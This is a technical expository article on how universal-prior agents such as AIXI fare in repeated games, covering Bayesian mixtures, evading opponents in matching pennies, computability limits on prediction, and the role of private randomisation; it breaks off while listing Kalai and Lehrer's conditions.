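# How agents with a universal prior can fail in games against intelligent opponents

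## The universal prior, the agent built on it, and what would count as a failure

A universal-prior agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns a nonzero prior probability to every hypothesis in a very large class, typically every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program can express. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with each observation, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction with sequential decision theory. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices, but theorists study it to understand how well an agent could learn and plan if computing power were no obstacle.

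Most results about agents with a universal prior concern a single agent in an unknown environment. In a game, the environment contains other agents, some of which may reason about the agent as carefully as it reasons about them. Some of the positive results then no longer apply, and others turn out to guarantee less than they seemed to. Telling these cases apart requires exact definitions, because a counterexample can refute one claim without refuting another that sounds similar.

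### Histories, policies and value

The formal setting is general reinforcement learning, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the fullest account of it for this purpose. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history $h$ lists every action and percept so far. A policy $\pi$ (game theorists say "strategy") maps each history to a probability distribution over the next action. An environment $\nu$ maps a history and the agent's latest action to a probability distribution over the next percept.

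Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next percept depends only on the previous one and the latest action. Here it may depend on the whole history, so the reward at step one million may depend on a move at step three. A single bad action may also cut off all later reward. Games need this generality because an opponent may remember a move and punish it much later.

The setting still has one strong simplification, which is that the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program, but it often fails for agents in the real world, whose hardware is part of the world they act on.

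Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the interaction never ends, a plain sum of them could be infinite, so each step $k$ gets a discount weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights have a finite total. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the total weight from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is the expected discounted reward still to come:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h\right]$$

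The expectation is over the futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ generate together. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ normalizes the value, so a policy that earns 3/4 at every step has value 3/4. The usual weights are geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the next reward has a tenth of the total weight, and the next 22 rewards, including that one, have about nine tenths.

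The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from $h$, and an optimal policy reaches it after every history. Such a policy exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts.

### Averaging over every hypothesis

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. A Bayesian agent begins instead with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in $h$, supposing that the agent takes the actions in $h$. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of the candidates, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights:

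$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(h), \qquad w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, loses weight if it gave them a lower one, and otherwise keeps the same weight. The agent's actions are only inputs to the candidates, so the agent learns nothing about the world from the fact that it chose one action over another. This seems harmless unless the world contains copies of the agent.

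The mixture is itself an environment, and a policy's value in it is the posterior average of its values in the candidates:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximises this average, rather than one that is optimal for the most likely candidate. It must use one policy for all the candidates, so the best value it can achieve in the mixture can be lower than the average, across candidates, that an agent would earn if it knew which one was true.

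A prior is universal if it leaves nothing in a very large class out. Solomonoff's version sets

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ to some fixed universal Turing machine, that is, a computer able to run any program. An environment with a ten-bit description gets weight 1/1024, one with a twenty-bit description about a millionth, and none gets zero. There is a second route to much the same place. Feed the machine random bits as its program, so that each program $p$ of length $|p|$ has chance $2^{-|p|}$, and ask how likely the machine is to print the percepts in $h$ when it receives the actions in $h$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give both constructions and treat them as equivalent, though the numbers need not coincide. The weights $2^{-K}$ also add up to less than 1, a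 defect that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note and set aside as unimportant.

AIXI is any policy that is optimal in this mixture; there may be more than one, because actions can tie. The definition doesn't specify which universal Turing machine to use. For pure prediction, the choice matters little in the long run, because switching machines changes program lengths, and therefore the bound on the number of errors, by at most a constant, though that constant may be large. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI's actions.

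### One update in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, agent 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Each cell lists agent 1's reward first.

| | Agent 2: heads | Agent 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose that agent 1 knows these rules and entertains only three hypotheses about agent 2. It then sees agent 2 show heads twice.

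| Hypothesis about agent 2 | Prior | Probability of two heads | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Alternates, starting with heads | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/9 |

The products add up to 9/16, which is the probability the mixture gave to two heads in a row. Dividing each product by 9/16 gives the posterior. Agent 1 now expects heads next with probability 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. Playing heads has an expected reward of 17/18 and playing tails has one of 1/18, so agent 1 should play heads.

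The mixture does not approach that end point steadily. Before the first round it gives heads a probability of 7/8. After one head the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the probability of another head falls to 9/14 because the alternating hypothesis now predicts tails. A second head rules out that hypothesis. If the third round is tails, "always heads" is ruled out too, the fair coin has all the weight, and agent 1 can expect 1/2 a round whatever it plays.

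With a universal prior, the same sum has infinitely many rows. One of them is "heads a thousand times, then tails forever". Nine hundred heads in a row are consistent with this hypothesis, so its weight is low only because its program is longer. In other rows, agent 2's move depends on what agent 1 did earlier. Still other rows have no agent 2, and the rewards come from a different mechanism that happens to fit the observations so far.

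### What the agent learns if the truth is in the class

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and suppose that it is one of the candidates. The positive results all start from an inequality known as dominance:

$$\xi(h) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one term of the sum that defines the left-hand side, and no other term is negative. Dominance limits how often the agent can be wrong. If the opponent plays a fixed sequence of heads and tails, and the agent always bets on the side it thinks more likely, then a wrong bet means that the mixture gave the actual side a probability of at most 1/2. Every error therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the sequence so far, and by dominance that probability can never fall below $w(\mu)$. The agent therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ errors over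 an infinite game. This bound is one error if the truth has prior weight 1/2, two if it has 1/4, and at most $K(\mu)$ under the Solomonoff prior. If agent 2 in the example alternates, agent 1's only wrong bet is in round two.

Against an opponent who randomises, no such count is possible, since nobody can call a fair coin. The general result concerns probabilities. Leike draws on a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, from which it follows that a mixture that dominates the truth also merges with it: with probability 1, the agent's forecast of the entire future, given the history so far, comes arbitrarily close to the correct forecast. Values follow along. A value is an average of something between 0 and 1, so two values cannot differ by more than the two forecasts behind them do. Hence, for any policy $\pi$ that the agent actually follows in $\mu$,

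$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

This is on-policy value convergence, and it has no guaranteed rate. Leike notes that in Solomonoff's case the predictor makes few errors, yet the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol can approach 1 more slowly than any computable rate.

Membership in the class is enough for these results, but prediction can succeed without it. For example, no program describes a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. But Solomonoff's mixture gives positive weight to rational biases arbitrarily close to the coin's, and Leike shows that it predicts the coin well in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. So showing that the agent fails against an opponent outside the class requires a further argument about that particular opponent, beyond the proof that it lies outside.

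The more serious limit is that the convergence result compares two values of the policy the agent follows. It does not compare either with the optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$, so the agent's value may stay below the optimum forever.

A small case shows how. Action A pays 0.6 every time, and the agent knows this. Action B pays either 1 every time, with prior probability 1/10, or 0 every time, with probability 9/10. A single try would settle which. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, playing A for ever has value 0.6. Trying B once and then sticking with the better action has value

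$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6) = 0.586$$

So the agent never tries B. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent predicts its own reward perfectly but gets 0.4 less than it could at every step. Its beliefs about B never change, because playing A produces no evidence about B. A somewhat more patient agent, with $\gamma$ above about 0.93, would try B. But patience doesn't always help. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that make even a patient agent follow a policy someone else has chosen, as long as the policy's expected future reward is not too low.

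This difficulty did not show in matching pennies because agent 1 knew the rules. When it lost a round with heads, it could infer that tails would have won. An agent that must also learn the rules cannot infer this, because its class contains environments in which the side it has never played gives a different reward.

### Other agents as part of the environment

A multi-agent environment $\sigma$ takes an action from each of $n$ agents at every step and returns a percept to each. Agent $i$ sees only its own actions and percepts, so it sees the other players' moves only if $\sigma$ includes them in its observations. Leike and colleagues define agent $i$'s subjective environment $\sigma_i$ by combining the rules of the game with the other players' policies and averaging over whatever agent $i$ cannot see. The result is an environment in the ordinary sense. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth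 for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) confirms in an appendix that $\sigma_i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s own policy. Every result for a single agent therefore applies to agent $i$ too, as long as $\sigma_i$ is in the agent's class.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a more interesting subjective environment than matching pennies does. Each player cooperates or defects, with these rewards:

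| | Agent 2: cooperates | Agent 2: defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1: defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, receiving 1 instead of 3/4 if the other cooperates and 1/4 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1/4, less than the 3/4 each would get if both cooperated.

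If the game is repeated and agent 2 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying agent 1's previous move, agent 1's subjective environment is a very small machine with one bit of memory. After agent 1 cooperates, cooperating again gives a reward of 3/4 and defecting gives 1. After it defects, the rewards for cooperating and defecting are 0 and 1/4. Cooperating forever has value 3/4. Defecting forever gives 1 in the first round and 1/4 in every later round, for a value of $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$, so cooperating is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3. Agent 1 can work this out from the payoffs and the one bit of memory, without knowing that there is a second player.

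A best response is a policy that earns the most possible in the subjective environment that the other players create. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ is an ε-best response after history $h$ if it comes within ε of that:

$$V^{*}_{\sigma_i}(h) - V^{\pi_i}_{\sigma_i}(h) < \varepsilon$$

When every player's policy is an ε-best response, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. In one round of matching pennies, the only exact equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Suppose agent 1 tosses a fair coin but agent 2 plays heads 55% of the time. Agent 1 earns 0.5 and could earn 0.55 by always playing heads. Agent 2 can't gain by changing its policy, because every policy earns 0.5 against a fair coin. The largest available improvement is 0.05, so this pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε above 0.05.

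### Three claims that a game can refute

Saying that a universal-prior agent fails in some game can mean that any one of at least three claims is false. The prediction claim is that the agent's probabilities for its opponent's next moves approach the true ones along the history that actually unfolds. The earnings claim is that the agent comes to earn as much as it could have, so that the gap $V^{*}_{\mu}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$ shrinks to zero. The equilibrium claim is that when several such agents play each other, for any ε above zero, their policies eventually form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

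Dominance supports the prediction claim only when the opponent's behaviour is in the class, and even then it does not imply the earnings claim. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat soon predicts defection perfectly and earns 1/4 a round. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it could cooperate, earning nothing for one round and 3/4 in every round after that, for a value of 0.675. If the agent's prior leads it to expect that cooperation will never increase its reward, it has no reason to try cooperating.

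Conversely, an agent can predict badly without earning less. Suppose agent 1 plays matching pennies against a fair coin, and its prior contains only two hypotheses, that the opponent shows heads with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1. Its forecasts never converge to the true probability of 1/2, but it loses nothing because every policy earns 1/2 a round on average against a fair coin. A bad prediction reduces the agent's payoff only if a better one would have led to a better move.

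"What it could have earned" also has two readings, which can give very different results. The gap in the earnings claim compares the agent with the best policy from the present history onwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might cooperate until the agent first defects and then defect for ever. An agent that defects in every round loses the chance of lasting cooperation in round one. From round two, however, defecting is the best it can do, so the gap is zero and the earnings claim holds. Measured from the start, the agent gets 1/4 a round where steady cooperation would have earned 3/4, and its total shortfall (its regret) keeps growing. Leike connects the two standards by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which it can't do against an opponent that never forgives a defection.

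The equilibrium claim amounts to the earnings claim for every player at once, so one player who keeps falling short is enough to refute it. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. For example, two players who defect forever are in equilibrium and earn 1/4 each. An agent's failure against a program built to outguess it does not refute the claim, because several agents of its kind may still settle into equilibrium with one another. Whether they settle depends largely on whether each one's prior gives positive weight to what the others actually do, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

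## An opponent that computes the agent's next move

If agent 2 in matching pennies can work out agent 1's next move before making its own, it can show the opposite side and never lose a round. An opponent that does this is called an evading opponent, or evader. It needs only a copy of agent 1's decision rule, the history so far, and enough computing power to run the rule on that history.

The construction is easiest to see in prediction, where a predictor takes no actions and only guesses the next bit of a sequence.

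### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Take any deterministic predictor $p$, meaning a rule that maps the bits so far to a guess. Run $p$ on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess. Run it again on that one bit, write down the opposite again, and carry on:

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{empty}), \qquad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \qquad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1 x_2), \quad \dots$$

Every guess is wrong by construction. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of guesses, the evader writes down whichever bit has the lower probability.

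Suppose the predictor guesses the bit that has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 if the counts are equal. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the guess is 1 and the next bit is 0. The counts are equal again, so the guess is 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence is 101010..., a simple alternating pattern, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. Adding a rule to detect alternation would create a new predictor, which a different sequence would defeat.

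Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses this construction to prove that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, where learning a sequence means making only finitely many errors on it. Adding a few lines to a predictor's program $p$ to flip its output gives a program that generates the evading sequence. So a predictor with a short program fails on a sequence with a short program. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore have a program of at least about $n$ bits itself. Legg also shows that such predictors exist and need only slightly more than $n$ bits, so the bound is close to the best possible. Giving the predictor more time per guess doesn't help, because the evader can always do the small extra computation needed to flip one bit. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning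 with Computational Models*, conclude that there is no hope of implementing a general algorithm that could learn any computable data.

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so Legg's theorem does not apply to it, and it learns every computable sequence. A sequence that evades it still exists mathematically, with each bit defined as the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the earlier bits. But no program can generate this sequence. If one could, the sequence would have positive prior weight and the predictor would make only finitely many errors on it, which contradicts its being wrong on every bit.

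Legg's evader has the predictor's program built in. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard (2008) studied a more even contest between two programs, a predictor and an evader, in which neither starts with a copy of the other. Each sees the other's past bits, and both choose their next bit at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins.

Hibbard's main result is that, for any computable limit on how many steps an evader may take to produce its $n$th bit, there is a predictor that makes only finitely many errors against any evader within the limit. After $n$ rounds, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits as a candidate evader, stopping each one at the time limit. It discards the candidates that disagree with the bits so far and uses the first one left on its list to predict the next bit. Flipping the output of the same program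 gives an evader that eventually beats every predictor within the limit. So neither role has a built-in advantage, and the player with enough computing resources to simulate all its possible opponents wins. Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources. Winning this way takes a lot of computation, since there are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and the number doubles with each further bit.

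He also ran the game with much weaker players, which used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. A player's table grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them, unless random moves were frequent enough to stop either player from pulling ahead. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only a couple of simple algorithms.

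Hibbard also observes that the sequences that defeat a good predictor all take a very large amount of computation, which limits the practical significance of Legg's theorem. One predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit can be computed within $2^n$ steps. Beyond $n = 400$, that limit exceeds $10^{120}$ operations, the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of the most the universe can have performed so far. The predictor could therefore learn every sequence that anything in the universe could generate, but the one in the proof is far too slow to run in this universe.

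### Why the scoring rule matters

A predictor can be wrong every time without failing completely, depending on how its predictions are scored. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit, and its loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that appears. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8. Over $T$ rounds, a mixture $\xi$ has a total loss of $-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:T})$, where $x_{1:T}$ is the sequence up to round $T$.

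Let one of the hypotheses in the mixture be a fair coin, with prior weight $2^{-K}$. A fair coin gives every string of $T$ bits the probability $2^{-T}$, so by dominance $\xi(x_{1:T}) \ge 2^{-K} \cdot 2^{-T}$. On the other side, the evader always picks a bit to which the mixture gives at most 1/2, so $\xi(x_{1:T}) \le 2^{-T}$. Taking logarithms,

$$T \;\le\; -\log_2 \xi(x_{1:T}) \;\le\; T + K$$

Announcing 1/2 in every round would give a total loss of exactly $T$ bits. The universal mixture therefore loses at most $K$ bits more than that, however long the game runs, even though the evader designs the sequence to increase its loss.

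This limits how often the mixture can be overconfident. If it gives one bit a probability of 0.6, the other bit appears and the log loss is 1.32 bits, which is 0.32 more than if it had given each bit a probability of 1/2. With $K = 10$, the mixture can give a bit a probability of 0.6 or more in at most 31 rounds, and 0.51 or more in at most 343. The probabilities converge to 1/2, which seems a sensible response to a sequence that the mixture can't predict.

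Now suppose the predictor has to output "0" or "1". It picks the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and the evader produces the other one. The prediction is wrong whether that probability was 0.5000001 or 0.99. An exact tie does not help, because a deterministic predictor needs a rule for breaking ties and the evader can apply the same rule.

With the three-hypothesis prior used earlier for matching pennies, the agent first forecasts heads with probability 7/8. The evader shows tails, which gives the agent a loss of 3 bits and rules out every hypothesis except the fair coin. Each later round adds 1 bit, for a total loss of $T + 2$ bits. This equals the upper bound, because the fair coin's prior weight was $2^{-2}$.

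Contributors to the online forum LessWrong argued in 2011 over whether Solomonoff's predictor can lose, and compared three games. The first uses the logarithmic score. In the second, players start with some money and can bet up to all of it on the next bit at even odds. In the third, players must guess the next bit, and they win a dollar if they are right and lose a dollar if they are wrong. The small prior gets the following results after $T$ rounds against its evader.

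| Game | The mixture | A player who treats every bit as a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | pays $T + 2$ bits | pays $T$ bits |
| Betting at even odds, no debt | keeps 1/4 of its money | keeps all its money |
| Forced guess for one dollar | loses $T$ dollars | breaks even on average by tossing a coin |

The betting game is equivalent to the logarithmic game. A bettor who wants the fastest long-run growth stakes a fraction of the money equal to the difference between the two probabilities, which in the first round is 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4. That bet loses, leaving a quarter of the money, and from then on the mixture gives each bit probability 1/2 and bets nothing. In general, each round multiplies the money by twice the probability that the mixture gave to the actual bit, so the mixture always keeps at least $2^{-K}$ of what it started with.

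The forced-guess game has no such floor. A player who always calls heads, or one who always calls tails, may do much better than the mixture. Each of these two players wins what the other loses, so at any time at least one of them has no net loss, while the mixture has lost $T$ dollars.

Some contributors thought the forced-guess game was unfair. They argued that the predictor is correctly uncertain about the next bit but has to guess anyway, so a tiny preference for one bit can lead to a full loss. They also pointed out that the same trick works against any deterministic method of guessing, so it isn't an objection to Solomonoff's in particular. Others replied that people often have to guess in real life too, and that an argument against every method can still be sound, at least against the claim that some method wins every game. Contributors also discussed whether such adversarial sequences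 are rare enough to ignore. Calling them rare would require a prior that also covers uncomputable worlds, and it isn't clear that a satisfactory one exists.

One side seems to be judging the agent's probabilities and the other its decisions. The universal mixture has a guarantee for its logarithmic score, which measures how good the probabilities are. That guarantee doesn't carry over to forced guesses when the opponent picks its bit by computing the agent's decision. An agent playing matching pennies has to show heads or tails, so the forced guess is the relevant game for it.

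### When the agent acts

AIXI is agent 1 in a game of matching pennies against an evader, and it knows nothing about the rules. As in Wyeth and colleagues' setup, its only percept is its reward. After each history $h$, the evader computes the action $\pi(h)$ that AIXI's policy prescribes and shows the other side, so AIXI gets 0 in every round.

AIXI's class of environments includes one where the reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The program for this zero environment is very short, and every percept so far agrees with it, so its posterior weight never falls. If the program is 10 bits long, dominance limits the total log loss of AIXI's reward forecasts to 10 bits over the infinite game. AIXI can therefore give a reward of 1 a probability of at least 1/2 in at most 10 rounds, and at least 1/10 in at most 65, after which it predicts its own losses almost perfectly.

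The zero environment is nevertheless the wrong hypothesis:

| Action after history $h$ | Reward in the zero environment | Reward against the evader |
|---|---|---|
| The one AIXI's policy prescribes | 0 | 0 |
| The other one | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always did the opposite of what AIXI's policy prescribes would win every round. In the notation used earlier, $V^{*}_{\mu}(h) = 1$ and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = 0$ after every history, so the gap between them always stays at its maximum, which refutes the earnings claim. On-policy value convergence still holds, because AIXI expects its policy to earn almost nothing and it earns nothing. This is true even though the true environment is not in the class, because the class contains the zero environment, which produces the same percepts as the true one on every history that AIXI's own behaviour generates.

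AIXI may try both actions here, unlike the agent in the earlier case, which never tried action B. It may show heads and tails a million times each and still lose every round. Whatever AIXI does at a given history is what its policy prescribes, and the evader has already computed that action. A single deviation that the evader could not foresee would let AIXI distinguish the evader from the zero environment, because the reward would be 1 against the evader and 0 in the zero environment.

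If agent 1 knows the rules, the zero environment is not among its hypotheses, because under the rules one of the two sides has to win. It can be unsure only about how agent 2 chooses its moves based on the past, which is the prediction problem again. Suppose agent 1 cares only about the current round, so it always shows the side it thinks agent 2 is more likely to show. The log-loss calculation then applies, and agent 1's forecasts of agent 2's moves converge to 1/2. Agent 1 expects to win about half of the next thousand rounds, wins none of them, and still expects to win about half of the thousand after that.

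So knowing the rules makes the agent's forecasts worse. The history determines agent 2's next move, but the informed agent keeps giving heads and tails equal probability, so it is a counterexample to the prediction claim as well as the earnings claim. AIXI, which doesn't know the rules, eventually forecasts correctly but gets the same reward of 0.

### How much computing power the evader needs

No ordinary program can play the evader against AIXI. Suppose one could, and that it held AIXI's reward at 0 forever. The environment it created would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight, say 1/1000. That weight could never fall, because the environment predicts every percept with certainty. Some policy wins every round in this environment, so AIXI must value that policy at 1/1000 or more. Meanwhile, the value AIXI expects from its current policy falls towards 0. Once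 it drops below 1/1000, the current policy is no longer the best one in the mixture, which is a contradiction because AIXI by definition follows the best policy.

A successful evader must therefore compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. It could be a machine with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as whether a given program ever halts, though answers about halting alone are not enough to compute AIXI's actions exactly. The argument shows only that a computable opponent cannot hold AIXI's reward at 0 forever. Such an opponent may still do AIXI a good deal of harm.

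*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) classifies repeated matching pennies by what each player can compute. Wyeth and colleagues cite it as an early treatment of matching pennies in computability theory. A player's strategy is a program that reads the record of past wins and losses and produces the next bit.

Brand and Dowe prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium when both sides use only programs that always halt and each side draws its program at random from any distribution it likes. For any distribution one side chooses, the other has a single program that wins almost all the time. For example, suppose that a list of a million programs covers 99% of the distribution. The winning program predicts the opponent's moves using the first program on the list, switches to the second after an error, and so on. In 99% of cases it makes at most a million errors, which is a negligible share of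 an infinite game. This method works equally well for matching and for evading, so the advantage lies with whichever side can respond to the other's choice.

The game is no longer symmetric if the programs need not halt. Suppose a player shows 1 if its program halts and 0 if it runs for ever. This match can't be played in practice, because no one could wait for ever to see a 0. In this version, the matching player has one strategy that loses only finitely many rounds against every opponent in the class. It too goes down a list of programs, moving on after each loss, but it can use the complete list. It can copy any program's answer by running that program and halting only if it halts. An evader would have to halt exactly when the other program never halts, which no program of this kind can always do. Equal power therefore isn't enough for evading in this version, because the evader needs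 to be able to reverse every answer the other player could give. Brand and Dowe show that the same holds at every higher level, where the programs may consult oracles.

The issue is older than AIXI. Brand and Dowe trace the game to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used an informal version to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson replied with a proof that relies on the halting problem, though it doesn't mention Turing machines. In effect, they denied that the predictor and the person trying to avoid prediction could both finish their calculations.

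An evader needs no oracle against a time-bounded agent, because the agent is an ordinary program. The evader can run that program and flip the result, which takes barely longer than the agent's own computation. That running time is usually still long enough to exclude the evader from the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent tests every program of up to 20 bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps. It then spends about two million times $t$ steps on a move. An evader that runs this agent needs at least as long, far more than the $t$ steps the agent allows each program. Raising $t$ lengthens the agent's computation by the same factor, so the evader is still too slow.

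The best-known agent of this sort is AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the programs it uses to running time $t$ and length $l$. Each program must supply a lower bound on the expected reward AIXI would calculate, along with a proof that the bound is correct. AIXI-tl acts on the highest bound. The LessWrong post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which this reliance on proof might stop AIXI-tl from learning something trivial, even though no opponent is trying to outguess it.

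In each round the agent sees a 512-bit string and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. Button 1 always pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing. The agent then sees a 256-bit string whose SHA-512 hash is the 512-bit string. SHA-512 is a standard function that is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Any person would soon stop looking at the strings and keep pressing 1.

The post suggests that AIXI would mostly do the same. It would find the pattern that every long string is the hash of a short one, and with unlimited computing power it could check that the current string fits. AIXI-tl can't check this before it moves, because there are about $10^{77}$ short strings to search and it has no proof that any of them hashes to the current string. So it has to treat the current round as an exception to the pattern in all the earlier ones. Its bet on what the buttons do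 in an exceptional round then depends on its prior, which might favour button 0. Experience would never correct this, because each new round looks exceptional in the same way when the agent has to choose.

A commenter objected that the hash has nothing to do with the buttons, and that an agent that failed here would also fail if both strings were random noise. The author replied that AIXI-tl treats a string it can't prove to be a hash just as it would treat one it knew was not a hash, and that knowing this would be a good reason to suspect a new game. Noise does seem different, because it would give the agent no pattern for the present round to break. But the agent could treat the string as an exception without expecting the buttons to work differently, and the author doesn't prove otherwise. The example shows how AIXI-tl could fail to learn, but doesn't establish that it does. If the argument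 is right, an opponent would need almost no computing power to confuse such an agent, since it would only have to make up a short string and hash it.

### Singling out one agent, and the private coin

Any agent will do badly against an opponent built specially to beat it, so perhaps losing to the evader proves very little. For example, in one environment, showing heads in the first round leads to a reward of 0 for ever and showing tails leads to 1 for ever. In another, the rewards are swapped. Every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 or less in at least one of the two, so it would be unreasonable to count this against AIXI or any other agent.

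Matching pennies differs from those two environments. In them, the first move decides everything and all policies are equally good from round two onwards, so the earnings claim still holds. Against the evader, the agent gets a new chance to win in every round, under rules that treat both sides of the coin alike. Agent 1 can also guarantee itself 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in private and showing the result. Every policy of agent 2 earns 1/2 against a fair coin, which leaves 1/2 for agent 1. Even an evader that computes agent 1's policy perfectly learns only that the chances are even. The complaint about special enemies therefore does not excuse the agent's result, because the coin-tosser faces the same enemies and earns 1/2, while every deterministic policy has an evader that holds it to 0.

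The randomness has to be real because, as Hibbard points out, an opponent with a large enough advantage in computing power will defeat a program that makes pseudo-random choices. Brand and Dowe showed with their list of a million programs that choosing a program at random once, before the game, isn't enough. Tossing a coin in each round amounts to choosing among uncountably many infinite bit strings, and almost none of those come from any program, so no list can cover them.

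Legg is less optimistic about randomness. He notes that an evader can simulate a probabilistic predictor to estimate how likely it is to predict each bit, then produce the less likely one. This keeps the predictor's success rate at no significantly more than 1/2, so he concludes that randomness doesn't fundamentally avoid the problem. That is a fair judgment for a predictor, since one that tosses a coin never learns anything. But 1/2 is also the most that anyone can guarantee in matching pennies, and an agent that wants reward does much better with 1/2 than with 0.

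A universal-prior agent could toss a coin, but its own calculation gives it no reason to. Let $V_H$ and $V_T$ be the values, in its mixture, of showing heads and showing tails and then playing optimally. If the agent shows heads with probability $q$, it expects

$$q\,V_H + (1 - q)\,V_T \;\le\; \max(V_H, V_T)$$

If the agent expects 0.5000001 from showing heads and 0.4999999 from showing tails, it expects 0.5 from tossing a fair coin, so it shows heads. Randomizing never has a higher expected value than the best single action, which is why, as Wyeth and colleagues note, a Bayes-optimal policy can always be deterministic. The evader computes that the agent will show heads and shows tails.

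The Bayesian agent fails because each environment in its mixture takes only the agent's action as input, not the probability with which the agent chose it. No environment in the mixture can therefore reward choosing between two actions by coin toss more than taking the better action. The advantage of randomizing appears only when one compares whole policies against an opponent that adapts to the policy, as algorithms with guarantees against every opponent do. The Bayesian agent gave such opponents no weight, so it always chose correctly by its own beliefs, but that is little help if it may meet an opponent with more computing power than itself.

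The agent might randomise only when $V_H = V_T$ exactly. It then rates every $q$ as equally good, so its calculation gives it no reason to choose $q = 1/2$ over any other value.

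## Learning an opponent that the prior includes, and why an equal is left out

No program can play the evader against AIXI, so AIXI's prior gives the evader no weight. But Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that when every player's prior does give weight to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict one another and end up playing as they would in an equilibrium. They start with private beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, without being told which equilibrium to play.

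### The theorem and its conditions

Kalai and Lehrer assume that:

- the players repeat the same game for ever and discount future payoffs;
- each player knows its own payoff for every combination of moves, though not necessarily anyone else's;
- after each round, every player sees all the moves;
- each player believes that the others choose their moves independently of one another;
- each player's policy is a best response to that player's beliefs;
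- any set of infinite courses of play that has positive probability under the actual policies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs.

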